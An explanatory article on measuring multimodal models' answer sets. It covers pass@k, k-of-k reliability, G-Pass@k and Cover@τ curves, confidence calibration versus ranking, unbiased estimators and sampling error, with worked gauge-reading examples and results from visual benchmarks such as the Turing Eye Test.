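# Calibration of multimodal models' answer sets: pass@k, k-of-k reliability and overconfidence

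## Answers, samples and confidence in multimodal models

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images, and in some cases audio or video, along with text, and replies in text. If asked twice to read the pressure gauge in the same photograph, it may answer "2 bar" the first time and "3 bar" the second. An *answer set* is the set of distinct answers a model gives to one question, either when asked several times or when asked for several candidate answers at once.

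Researchers want to know whether a set of sampled answers contains the right answer, whether every answer in it is right, and whether the model's confidence shows which of these holds for a given question. A model can do well on one count and badly on the others. For example, it might give at least one right answer in ten tries for most questions, almost never give ten right answers in a row, and state 95% confidence in every answer. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which a model's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy.

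### How an image and a question become text

Most current multimodal models connect a vision encoder to a language model, an arrangement that *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A learned projector then maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. These visual tokens join the question's tokens in one sequence, and the language model processes both kinds in the same layers.

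The image loses detail during encoding. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the encoder divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token therefore summarises a 56 by 56 pixel square, and the averaging can blend a thin gauge needle with the dial behind it.

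After that the process is the same as in a text-only model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, take it step by step. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A formula with one adjustable setting, the temperature $T$, converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

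A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. With four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the top token has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.453 at temperature 2. A program called the decoder draws a token at random using these probabilities, so at temperature 1 it picks a token other than the top one more than one time in three. The decoder adds the token to the sequence, the model scores the vocabulary again, and these steps repeat until the answer is complete. A different early draw ("just past the 2" instead of "just short of the 3") changes the input to every later step.

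As the temperature approaches zero, the top token takes all the probability and the decoder always picks it, which is called greedy decoding. This should give the same answer every time, but often it doesn't. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature 0. Many people, including the programmer Willison (2025), had attributed such variation to rounding in parallel arithmetic. The lab traced it to batching. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the low-level computation. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation barely changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 and mostly affects those between 0.2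 and 0.8.

Evaluators still like temperature 0 because it gives a single clean score. *GYROval* relays a warning from Miller, who has written on the statistics of model evaluations, that lowering the temperature can bias the result. At temperature 0, decoding is greedy, so the model always produces the most probable token. With a one-token answer, it always passes a question if the right token has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, and always fails if the right token has 0.4 and a wrong token has 0.6, although the probabilities are close to even in both cases. Some reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do not accept a temperature of 0, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes in describing its test procedure.

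### Grading, and the success probability p

Every measure of an answer set depends on grading each answer. The simplest method, exact match, compares the answer with a reference character by character, so it marks "2.0 bar" wrong when the reference is "2 bar" unless someone has written a rule for it. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by asking for an option letter. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which put the same questions to models repeatedly, used this format because single letters are easy to check for both consistency and correctness. However, a model guessing blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time. For open-ended answers, many evaluators use a model judge, a second language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer matches the reference. A judge can accept "two bar" and "about 2 bar", but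 it also makes mistakes, which affect every figure computed from its grades.

The verdict is usually 1 or 0. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026), a method for estimating the uncertainty of multimodal models, defines it as 1 when the response matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

A model's answers to the same question can vary between samples, so each question has a *success probability* $p$, the chance that one sample is right for a fixed model, image, prompt and temperature. If $c$ of $n$ samples are right, the natural estimate of $p$ is $c/n$, which is rough for small $n$. With ten samples and a true $p$ of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16, so getting 3 out of 10 right does not rule out a $p$ of 0.5.

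A benchmark's reported accuracy is the average of $p$ over its questions, so it doesn't show how $p$ varies between them. A model with $p = 0.5$ on every question scores 50%, and so does a model with $p = 1$ on half the questions and $p = 0$ on the rest. On any question, ten samples from the first model will nearly always include a right answer but almost never all be right. Ten samples from the second model will all be right on half the questions and all be wrong on the others.

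$p$ also depends on the sampling settings. Lau and colleagues grade an answer drawn at temperature 0.01 and estimate the model's uncertainty from other samples drawn at temperature 1. This design is sensible for predicting errors in the graded answer, but the success rate at temperature 1 may differ from the rate at 0.01.

### Three ways to obtain an answer set

The most common way to get several answers is to run the model $k$ times on the same input, starting fresh each time so that no sample influences another. This needs no special prompt, and $p$ applies to each draw separately, but it takes computing time. When Lau and colleagues timed their method on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, five samples took about 1.0 second per question and fifty took 8.4 seconds.

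Another method uses a single query to ask for a list of candidate answers with a confidence for each. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with multiple-choice questions, asking for a probability for every option in one response. The numbers need not add up to 1, so the model can rate two options as likely, or all of them as unlikely. List items are not independent draws, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its input. A model asked for five answers also tends to give five, whether or not it has five plausible ones. For both reasons, $p$ does not apply to list items.

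Either kind of set can be cut down with a threshold. Keep only the answers that recur in, say, half the samples, or that the model rates above some level of confidence, and what remains is a *confident answer set*. Suppose that three photographs all show a gauge at 2 bar, and that a model answers ten times for each (the figures are invented):

| Photograph | Ten samples | Estimated $p$ | Answers in at least half the samples | Truth among the ten? | All ten right? |
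|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | "2" ten times | 1.0 | "2" | yes | yes |
| Blurred | "3" six times, "2" three times, "4" once | 0.3 | "3" | yes | no |
| Unusual scale | "3" ten times | 0.0 | "3" | no | no |

On the blurred photograph, the threshold does harm by excluding the correct answer, "2", which is in the full set, from the confident set. Lowering the threshold to three samples in ten would return "2" to the confident set, alongside the wrong answer, "3".

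### Stated confidence, token confidence and agreement

*Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that the model writes out in words or numbers. Prompts for it vary widely. One that appears in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) has the model give two scores from 0 to 10, one for how well it has seen the image and one for its reasoning. Dang and colleagues ask for a probability for each option and enter 50 out of 100 when a reply omits the number. Small choices like this default can change the results, particularly for models that often fail to follow the format.

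*Token confidence* is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The most direct method is to multiply them, as one measure in *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) does. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer (two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35), so a long answer gets a lower score merely for being long. Averaging per token corrects for this. Dang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for a single option letter and rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to 1.

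*Agreement* is the share of samples that match the most common answer. Like grading, it requires deciding when two answers count as the same. High agreement does not mean the answer is correct. In the table, agreement is 0.6 for the blurred gauge and 1.0 for both the sharp photograph and the unusual scale, though the model is always right on the first of these two and always wrong on the second. Lau and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own sampling-based score, which cannot detect a *self-consistent error*, a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample.

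Welch and colleagues use a measure that falls between these categories. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of the token "yes" relative to that of "no". They call the result self-reported confidence, although the model never writes a number. It also differs from token confidence, because it uses the probability of a verdict on the answer rather than the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

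The choice of measure depends partly on access to the model. Agreement and stated confidence require only the model's text, but token confidence requires token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) notes that, for this reason, earlier work on stated confidence in proprietary models could not compare it with token confidence.

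### Calibration is not the same as ranking

A confidence score can be useful because it matches accuracy (calibration) or because it places right answers above wrong ones (ranking). Lau and colleagues use an extreme case to show that a score can be calibrated without ranking answers well. If a model gets exactly half its questions right and every answer has a confidence of 50%, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors.

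Conversely, a model can rank its answers perfectly and still be overconfident. Suppose it answers four questions, with 99% and 98% confidence in the two it gets right and 95% and 94% in the two it gets wrong. A cut-off at 97% would remove only the two errors. But mean confidence is 96.5% and accuracy is 50%, so the model is overconfident by 46.5 percentage points.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. Dang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark. Its two kinds of confidence were about equally well calibrated, with a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 7.6 points for token confidence and 6.0 for stated confidence. But AUROC was 91% for token confidence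 and only 70% for stated confidence, so choosing by calibration alone would have favored the one much worse at spotting mistakes. This may be partly because the benchmark was easy for the model. The precision-recall figures in the same results imply that it got about 89% right, and at that accuracy a model that writes "90%" after nearly every answer will look calibrated. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tested two small open models and found an even wider gap. Token confidence reached an AUROC of 99% at best, while stated confidence from the same model did no better than chance.

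Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. One can use questions with known answers to fit a curve that maps each raw score to the accuracy observed at that score. Lau and colleagues did this with a fifth of their data and cut the average calibration error of their own score on image questions from 0.070 to 0.029. A rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it would correct the overconfident model above but wouldn't help the one that always gives 50%. The curve may not hold on questions harder than those used to fit it.

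When a model may decline to answer, ranking matters more than calibration. Welch and colleagues study models that answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold. They judge confidence scores mainly by how well the scores rank answers, because many effective scores are not probabilities. Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself, for instance to decide whether a 20% risk of error justifies paying a human to check.

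### What "coverage" means

Welch and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. In work on repeated sampling, it often means the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. In conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a threshold for answer sets, it means how often the set contains the correct answer. Only the last two senses, which are closely related, depend on correctness. If a model answers every question and gets 40% right on a single try, its coverage is 100% in the first sense and 40% in the other two.

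*Set coverage* is the share of questions whose answer set contains a correct answer. Pass@k, the standard measure for repeated sampling, is set coverage when the set consists of all $k$ samples. *Answer rate* is the share of questions that a model answers when it can abstain. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the answer rate, but it lowers set coverage only if the answers it removes include correct ones.

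## Measuring one right answer in k against k right answers in k

Suppose a model answers the same question $k$ times, starting fresh each time, and each answer is right with probability $p$. The chance that all $k$ answers are wrong is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is right is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all $k$ are right is $p^k$. Averaging these over the questions in a benchmark gives the two standard measures for repeated sampling:

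$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[p^k\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right, and pass^k, or *k-of-k reliability*, is the probability that all $k$ are right. With $k = 1$, both equal ordinary accuracy. As $k$ grows, pass@k never falls and k-of-k reliability never rises. On the blurred gauge from the previous section, where $p$ is about 0.3, a model that takes five readings has an 83% chance of being right at least once and a 0.2% chance of being right every time.

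Both formulas assume that the samples are independent. Items in a list that a model writes in one response are not independent. In *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations*, Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2026) made separate answers dependent too, by altering language models so that information passes between several answers to one question as the model writes them. With one model, this raised the rate at which all the answers to a competition maths problem were correct, from 15.0% to 17.8%. One can still measure this rate directly, but can no longer predict it with $p^k$. In the extreme case, where all $k$ answers are copies of one another, the chance that at least one is right and the chance that all are right both equal $p$.

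### From code generation to customer service

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adapted it from Kulal and colleagues (2019) into the form that most papers now use. The paper also introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. A sample counts as right if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, which check the code's output for given inputs. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems when given one sample per problem, and 77.5% at least once when given 100.

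Three problems from the paper show where a rise like this comes from. A single Codex sample passes the tests with probability 0.9 on the easiest problem, 0.17 on the next and 0.005 on the hardest, an average of 36%. With 100 samples, Codex is almost certain to solve each of the two easier problems at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the hardest, so the average rises to 80%. Its ten-of-ten reliability, the chance that all ten samples pass, averages only 12% across the three problems, and nearly all of that comes from the easiest.

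One success in 100 is useful to a programmer, who can find the working sample by running unit tests. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the score if an oracle chooses the best of the $k$ samples. When they chose the sample with the highest average log probability per token, which requires no tests, the version of Codex that reached 77.5% solved only 44.5%. Someone photographing a pressure gauge has no unit tests, and neither do most people asking visual questions, so for them pass@k is an upper limit on what any method of choosing among the samples could achieve.

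K-of-k reliability came three years later, from work on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models as customer service agents for a shop or an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent passes a trial if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues proposed k-of-k reliability, written pass^k, because customer service needs an agent that succeeds consistently, not just once in several attempts. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded in about 61% of retail trials, but its eight-of-eight reliability was about 25%.

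That figure also depends on how GPT-4o's successes were spread across tasks. Eight-of-eight reliability would have been $0.61^8$, or 2%, if $p$ had been 0.61 on every task, and 61% if the agent had always succeeded on 61% of tasks and always failed on the rest. The observed 25% means that GPT-4o completed some tasks almost every time and was erratic on many others. One has to compute $p^k$ for each question and then average, because raising the average accuracy to the power $k$ usually gives a much lower number.

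*SEATauBench* (2026), a benchmark that adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to get a consistency ratio. This ratio is the chance that an agent that has completed a task once would complete it again in each of two more trials. The same calculation for GPT-4o's eight retail trials gives about 0.41.

### Two models with 50% accuracy

The previous section compared two models that both score 50% on a benchmark. Model A has $p = 0.5$ on every question, and Model B has $p = 1$ on half the questions and $p = 0$ on the rest. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair. With five samples per question, Model A has a pass@5 of $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9%, and a five-of-five reliability of $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. Model B scores 50% on both measures for any $k$, because all its samples for a given question get the same grade.

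Among models with 50% accuracy, Model A has the largest possible gap between pass@k and k-of-k reliability, and Model B has the smallest. More generally, for a model with accuracy $\mu$, pass@k lies between $\mu$ and $1-(1-\mu)^k$, and k-of-k reliability lies between $\mu^k$ and $\mu$.

The gap between the two measures has a direct meaning. It is the chance that a set of $k$ answers to the same question includes both right and wrong ones:

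$$\text{pass@}k - \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k-p^k\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $p$ is 0.5. For $k = 2$ it simplifies to $2p(1-p)$, twice the variance of a single graded answer. The gap therefore measures how much correctness varies between answers to the same question. It is zero for a model that is always right or always wrong, so a small gap is desirable only when accuracy is high.

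The gap also depends on the sampling temperature. Under greedy decoding without numerical noise, every $p$ is 0 or 1 and the gap disappears. Higher temperatures make samples more varied, which helps pass@k when $k$ is large. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If an evaluator picks a high temperature to maximise pass@k and then reports k-of-k reliability from the same samples, the model may look less reliable than it would be at a lower temperature.

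Neither measure depends on the model's stated confidence. If Models A and B stated 95% confidence in every answer instead of 50%, both would become overconfident by 45 percentage points, but their pass@5 and five-of-five reliability would not change. Neither measure depends on whether the wrong answers match, either. When Model B fails a question, it may give the same wrong answer five times (agreement of 1.0) or five different wrong answers (agreement of 0.2), and either set scores zero on both measures.

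### Estimating both measures from n samples

Since nobody can observe $p$ directly, an evaluator draws $n$ samples for each question and counts the number $c$ that are right. The obvious next step is to put $c/n$ in place of $p$ in the formulas, but this gives biased results. Chen and colleagues proposed an unbiased estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues gave the matching one for pass^k:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

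The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of groups of $k$ samples that can be chosen from $n$. Of these groups, $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only wrong answers and $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only right ones. On the blurred gauge, the model was right in three samples out of ten. Ten samples form 45 pairs. Both answers are wrong in 21 of these pairs and right in 3. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore (45 − 21)/45, or 53%, and the estimate of two-of-two reliability is 3/45, or 7%. Using 0.3 for $p$ would have given 51% and 9%.

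These estimators are unbiased because any group of $k$ independent samples has probability $p^k$ of being all correct, so the average over all groups has the same expected value. Using $c/n$ in place of $p$ amounts to drawing the $k$ samples with replacement, so a group can contain the same sample more than once. Repeats of a sample always have the same grade, which makes all-correct and all-wrong groups too common. As a result, pass@k is too low on average and k-of-k reliability is too high.

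The error can be large. For Model A with five samples per question, the $c/n$ method gives an average five-of-five reliability of 11.0% when the true figure is 3.1%, and an average pass@5 of 89.0% when the true figure is 96.9%. With 20 samples, it still puts five-of-five reliability at 4.8%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that for any $k$ above 1, the method overestimates pass^k whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues found that some of its underestimate of pass@k remains even when $n$ is more than five times $k$.

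This bias shrinks as $n$ grows, so a model can appear to improve on pass@k merely because someone sampled it more often. *PythonSaga* (2024), a code-generation benchmark, notes that StarCoder's developers used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models they reached through a commercial API. With the unbiased estimators, results from different sample sizes are comparable on average, though smaller samples give noisier results.

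### One curve behind both measures

Pass@k and k-of-k reliability each reduce the spread of $p$ across questions to a single number. Dragoi and colleagues propose showing the full spread with a curve they call Cover@τ. For each threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the curve $G(\tau)$ gives the share of questions on which $p$ is at least $\tau$. Model A's curve is 100% up to $\tau = 0.5$ and zero beyond it. Model B's curve is 50% at every threshold above zero.

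Both measures are weighted averages of this curve. For one question, the slope of $1-(1-p)^k$ as $p$ increases is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. Adding up the slope from 0 to $p$ gives back the original value:

$$1-(1-p)^k = \int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

A question contributes to this integral at every threshold up to its own $p$. In an average over all questions, the contribution at each threshold is therefore multiplied by the share of questions that reach it, $G(\tau)$. The same argument works for $p^k$, whose slope is $kp^{k-1}$:

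$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \int_0^1 k\tau^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The weights follow a Beta(1, k) distribution for pass@k and a Beta(k, 1) distribution for k-of-k reliability. When $k = 1$ the weights are flat, so both measures equal the area under the curve, which is ordinary accuracy. As $k$ grows, pass@k puts more weight on low thresholds and k-of-k reliability puts more on high ones. When $k = 5$, 67% of the weight in pass@5 falls on thresholds below 0.2, and 67% of the weight in five-of-five reliability falls on thresholds above 0.8. At $k = 100$ the average threshold is about 0.01 for pass@k and 0.99 for k-of-k reliability.

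If one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, it does at least as well on both measures for every $k$. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the measure. For every $k$ above 1, Model A beats Model B on pass@k but loses to it on k-of-k reliability. Dragoi and colleagues found a milder case among versions of one small language model that they had trained by different methods. Two of the versions had nearly equal accuracy on a set of integration problems, 59.7% and 58.6%. The more accurate one reached a $p$ of at least 0.2 on more problems (66% against 62%) but a $p$ of at least 0.8 on fewer (49% against 56%), so the less accurate one is the better choice for someone who needs dependable answers.

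An accurate curve requires a good estimate of $p$ for every question, which takes many samples. With ten samples, a question whose true $p$ is 0.5 has a 38% chance of producing fewer than five right answers. At a threshold of 0.5, Model A would appear to reach the threshold on about 62% of questions, when it actually does so on all of them. Sampling error turns a jump in the true curve into a slope in the estimated one, and the estimate is least accurate where the curve is steepest.

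### Requiring some but not all answers to be right

Between one right answer in $k$ and $k$ right answers in $k$ lie all the intermediate requirements, such as three in five. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, put them into one family, G-Pass@k. An evaluator chooses a fraction $\tau$, and the measure gives the probability that at least that fraction of $k$ samples is right. If $m$ is $\tau k$ rounded up to a whole number, the definition is

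$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=m}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}\right]$$

To estimate the measure from $n$ samples, one replaces each term with the share of groups of $k$ that contain exactly $j$ right answers, $\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}/\binom{n}{k}$. With $m = 1$ the measure is pass@k, and with $m = k$ it is k-of-k reliability. For values of $m$ in between, it is also a weighted average of the Cover@τ curve, with Beta(m, k − m + 1) weights that peak at higher thresholds as $m$ increases.

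The threshold has a different role here than in Cover@τ. In G-Pass@k it applies to the number of right answers in a set of $k$, which is partly luck, and in Cover@τ it applies to the underlying $p$. Model A reaches a Cover@τ threshold of 0.5 on every question, but it gets at least half of five answers right only 50% of the time. The table gives the full range for $k = 5$, with random guessing among four options for comparison:

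| Right answers required out of five | Model A | Model B | Random guessing, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 (pass@5) | 96.9% | 50% | 76.3% |
| At least 2 | 81.3% | 50% | 36.7% |
| At least 3 | 50.0% | 50% | 10.4% |
| At least 4 | 18.8% | 50% | 1.6% |
| All 5 (five-of-five) | 3.1% | 50% | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues also define a summary score, mG-Pass@k, which averages the results under the stricter half of the requirements. With 16 samples, it averages the scores for requiring at least 9 right answers, at least 10, and so on up to all 16.

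Each model was sampled 48 times per question on LiveMathBench, a set of text-only maths problems. Two open models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, had similar accuracy under greedy decoding (41.6% and 40.3%), but their 16-of-16 reliability was 32.9% and 19.1%. The contrast resembles the one between Models B and A but is much less extreme. DeepSeek R1, the strongest model in the test, had 81.1% greedy accuracy and 69.5% 16-of-16 reliability. All these models are now old, so the figures are useful mainly as evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in reliability.

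On a harder group of competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ gave at least one right answer in 16 attempts for 88.4% of questions and got all 16 right for 11.7%. It scored 27.3% with greedy decoding. All the models' greedy scores on this group are multiples of about 9.1%, which suggests that it has only 11 questions, too few for precise comparisons.

### Large k, guessing and grading errors

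As $k$ grows, $1-(1-p)^k$ approaches 1 for every $p$ above zero, so pass@k approaches the share of questions that the model has any chance of getting right. This share is not very informative when questions have few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and its pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 samples per problem. Picking among those 30 values at random would give a pass@100 of about 97%.

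Many visual benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, where the problem starts at much smaller values of $k$. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@5 of 76.3%, as the table above shows, and a pass@16 of 99%. A pass@5 of 80% on such a benchmark is less than four points above chance, so reports of multiple-choice pass@k should include the guessing score for the same $k$.

K-of-k reliability removes most of the effect of lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is 62.5% and its pass@5 is 88%, but its five-of-five reliability is 50%, almost exactly the share of questions it knows. K-of-k reliability removes this luck only if the guesses vary between samples. A model that always answers "C" when it does not know will be right every time on about a quarter of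 those questions, and resampling cannot distinguish them from the questions it can answer.

For large $k$, k-of-k reliability has the opposite weakness. It approaches the share of questions on which $p$ is exactly 1, so rare errors lower it sharply. A model with $p = 0.99$ on every question has a 100-of-100 reliability of only 37%.

Grading errors have similar effects. Suppose a model judge wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, independently for each sample. A model that is always right will appear to have a 16-of-16 reliability of 72%. If the judge instead wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, a model that is never right will appear to have a pass@16 of 28%. A judge that is accurate enough for measuring ordinary accuracy may therefore be too inaccurate for either measure at $k = 16$.

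A more basic mistake is to count unit tests as samples. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Dragoi and colleagues, describe evaluations of coding agents that set $n$ to the number of unit tests run on one submission and $c$ to the number that pass. These tests all check the same code, so they are not independent attempts. Under this method, an agent that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although both passed 40% of their tests and neither produced working code.

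In simulations with eight attempts per task, the mistaken method gave agents scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while counting whole attempts gave 0.00 to 0.12. The simulations show how large the error can be, but not how common it is in published results. Jiang and colleagues call their corrected measure reliability@k, a name that is easy to misread because the measure is pass@k with the right $n$ and requires only one success in $k$ attempts. On visual questions, the equivalent mistake would be to count the parts of one answer, such as five labels read from the same chart, as separate samples.

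### Sampling error

Even with the right estimator and the right $n$, a score from a limited number of samples is uncertain. Liu and colleagues observe that evaluators usually set $n$ equal to $k$ to save computing costs. There is then only one possible group of $k$ samples, and each question's estimate is either 0 or 1. Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the variance of the pass^k estimator on one question:

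$$\text{Var} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\left(p^{2k-r}-p^{2k}\right)$$

The weight $w_r$ is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of $k$ share exactly $r$ samples, which is $\binom{n-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r}$ divided by $\binom{n}{k}$. The more the groups overlap, the less information each one adds. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ gives the variance for pass@k. For Model A and $k = 5$, the standard error on one question is 17.4 percentage points with 5 samples and 4.3 with 20. Averaged over 100 questions, these fall to 1.7 and 0.4 points. The true five-of-five reliability is only 3.1%, so an error of 1.7 points is more than half the value being estimated, and the extra samples are well worth collecting.

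The formula requires the true $p$, but in practice evaluators use $c/n$ instead. As Milletarì and Kundu warn, this fails when all the samples have the same grade, because the estimated standard error is then zero. The model in the gauge example misread the unusual scale ten times out of ten, but this does not prove that it can never read the scale correctly. A model with a $p$ of 0.1 would fail all ten times 35% of the time, and a 95% upper limit on $p$ is 0.26.

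There is also uncertainty about the questions. If the aim is to know how well a model does on one fixed benchmark, only the sampling of answers matters, and more samples can make the error as small as one likes. If the aim is to know how well it reads gauges in general, the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample. Milletarì and Kundu treat them as independent draws from a larger population. For $M$ questions with $n$ samples each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

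$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\text{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}\right)$$

The term $\text{Var}(p)$ reflects differences between questions, so extra samples per question do not reduce it. The other term reflects variation within questions and shrinks as $n$ grows. Using more questions reduces both. The same pattern holds for pass@k and pass^k, except that $1-(1-p)^k$ or $p^k$ replaces $p$ in the between-question term, and the variance of the matching estimator replaces $p(1-p)/n$.

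A common error is to pool all the answers as if each came from a different question. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a standard error of 7.3 points from the formula above and 2.5 points from pooling, which is about 2.9 times too small. How much pooling understates the standard error depends on the model. With 100 questions and five samples each, pooling gives 2.2 points for both Model A and Model B. This is correct for Model A, whose questions are all equally hard. The correct figure for Model B is 5 points, because four of the five samples on each question add no information.

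The two terms also help an evaluator choose between adding questions and drawing more samples per question. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in that simulation, the two terms are equal at two samples per question. By 20 samples, variation within questions contributes only about a tenth as much variance as differences between questions, so new questions are a better use of further computing than new samples when measuring accuracy. Measuring k-of-k reliability and pass@k still requires $n$ to be well above $k$.

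When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question removes much of the variation between questions. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training in this way. On 104 banking tasks, its accuracy was 47.9% before and 62.4% after, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference was 1.2 points, whereas it would have been about 4.5 if each version had faced different tasks. Across all five of their business settings, the accuracy gain was clear, but the difference in pass@5 was within its margin of error. They caution that the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, can be too narrow for small benchmarks.

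## What repeated sampling shows on visual tasks

Pass@k grows with $k$ only when a benchmark has questions that the model answers correctly some of the time. The Codex evaluation had many such questions, but visual tasks vary more. On some, the model still fails after 32 attempts, and on others pass@k rises so fast that random guessing could explain much of the increase.

### Flat curves on the Turing Eye Test

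The flattest curves come from the Turing Eye Test, a set of 490 images that Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Position*. In 150 of the images, objects in a scene form the letters of a hidden word, which appears when the image is viewed at a small size. Another 150 show characters on curved and tilted surfaces, 150 are dot patterns like those in colour-blindness tests, and 40 merge several Chinese characters into one. The tasks are meant to be easy to see but hard to describe in words.

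Gao and colleagues tested 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o1, all of which newer models have since replaced. With one sample per image, 13 of the 15 got nothing right. With 32 samples, eight still got nothing right, and the best of the others solved two of 490 images. The paper reports that the largest gain from extra samples was under 4%, but Kimi-VL-A3B went from 0 to 5% on the merged characters, a gain of two images out of 40.

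A pass@32 of zero is strong evidence that $p$ is very low. If $p$ had been 1% on every image, a model would have read more than a quarter of them correctly at least once in 32 tries.

Gao and colleagues argue that the models lack visual evidence rather than varied reasoning. The vision encoder processes the image once, before the language model starts to reason about the question. Because its training rewards matching images to text, the encoder keeps what a caption would mention and tends to lose exact shapes and positions. The projector then turns two images with the same subject but different geometry into similar inputs for the language model. In the extreme case the inputs are identical, so the language model must give both images the same probabilities for every answer, even when the right answers differ, and each new sample is drawn from those probabilities. On one hidden-word image,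 for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a castle on a cliff, found no written text and answered "castle".

When a model has lost the visual evidence it needs, pass@k stays at zero only if the answer is hard to guess. Answers on the Turing Eye Test are words or strings of characters, so blind guesses almost never succeed. On multiple-choice benchmarks, repeated guessing can raise pass@k even without the evidence.

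The flat curves alone do not prove this explanation. The paper used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, which makes samples resemble one another and can flatten pass@k even on tasks that a model can do. A training experiment gives better evidence. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on three of the tasks and left the other parts unchanged. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@32:

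| Part trained | Hidden words | Curved characters | Dot patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.3% |
| Language model only | 0% / 2.7% | 0% / 0% | 0.7% / 14.0% |
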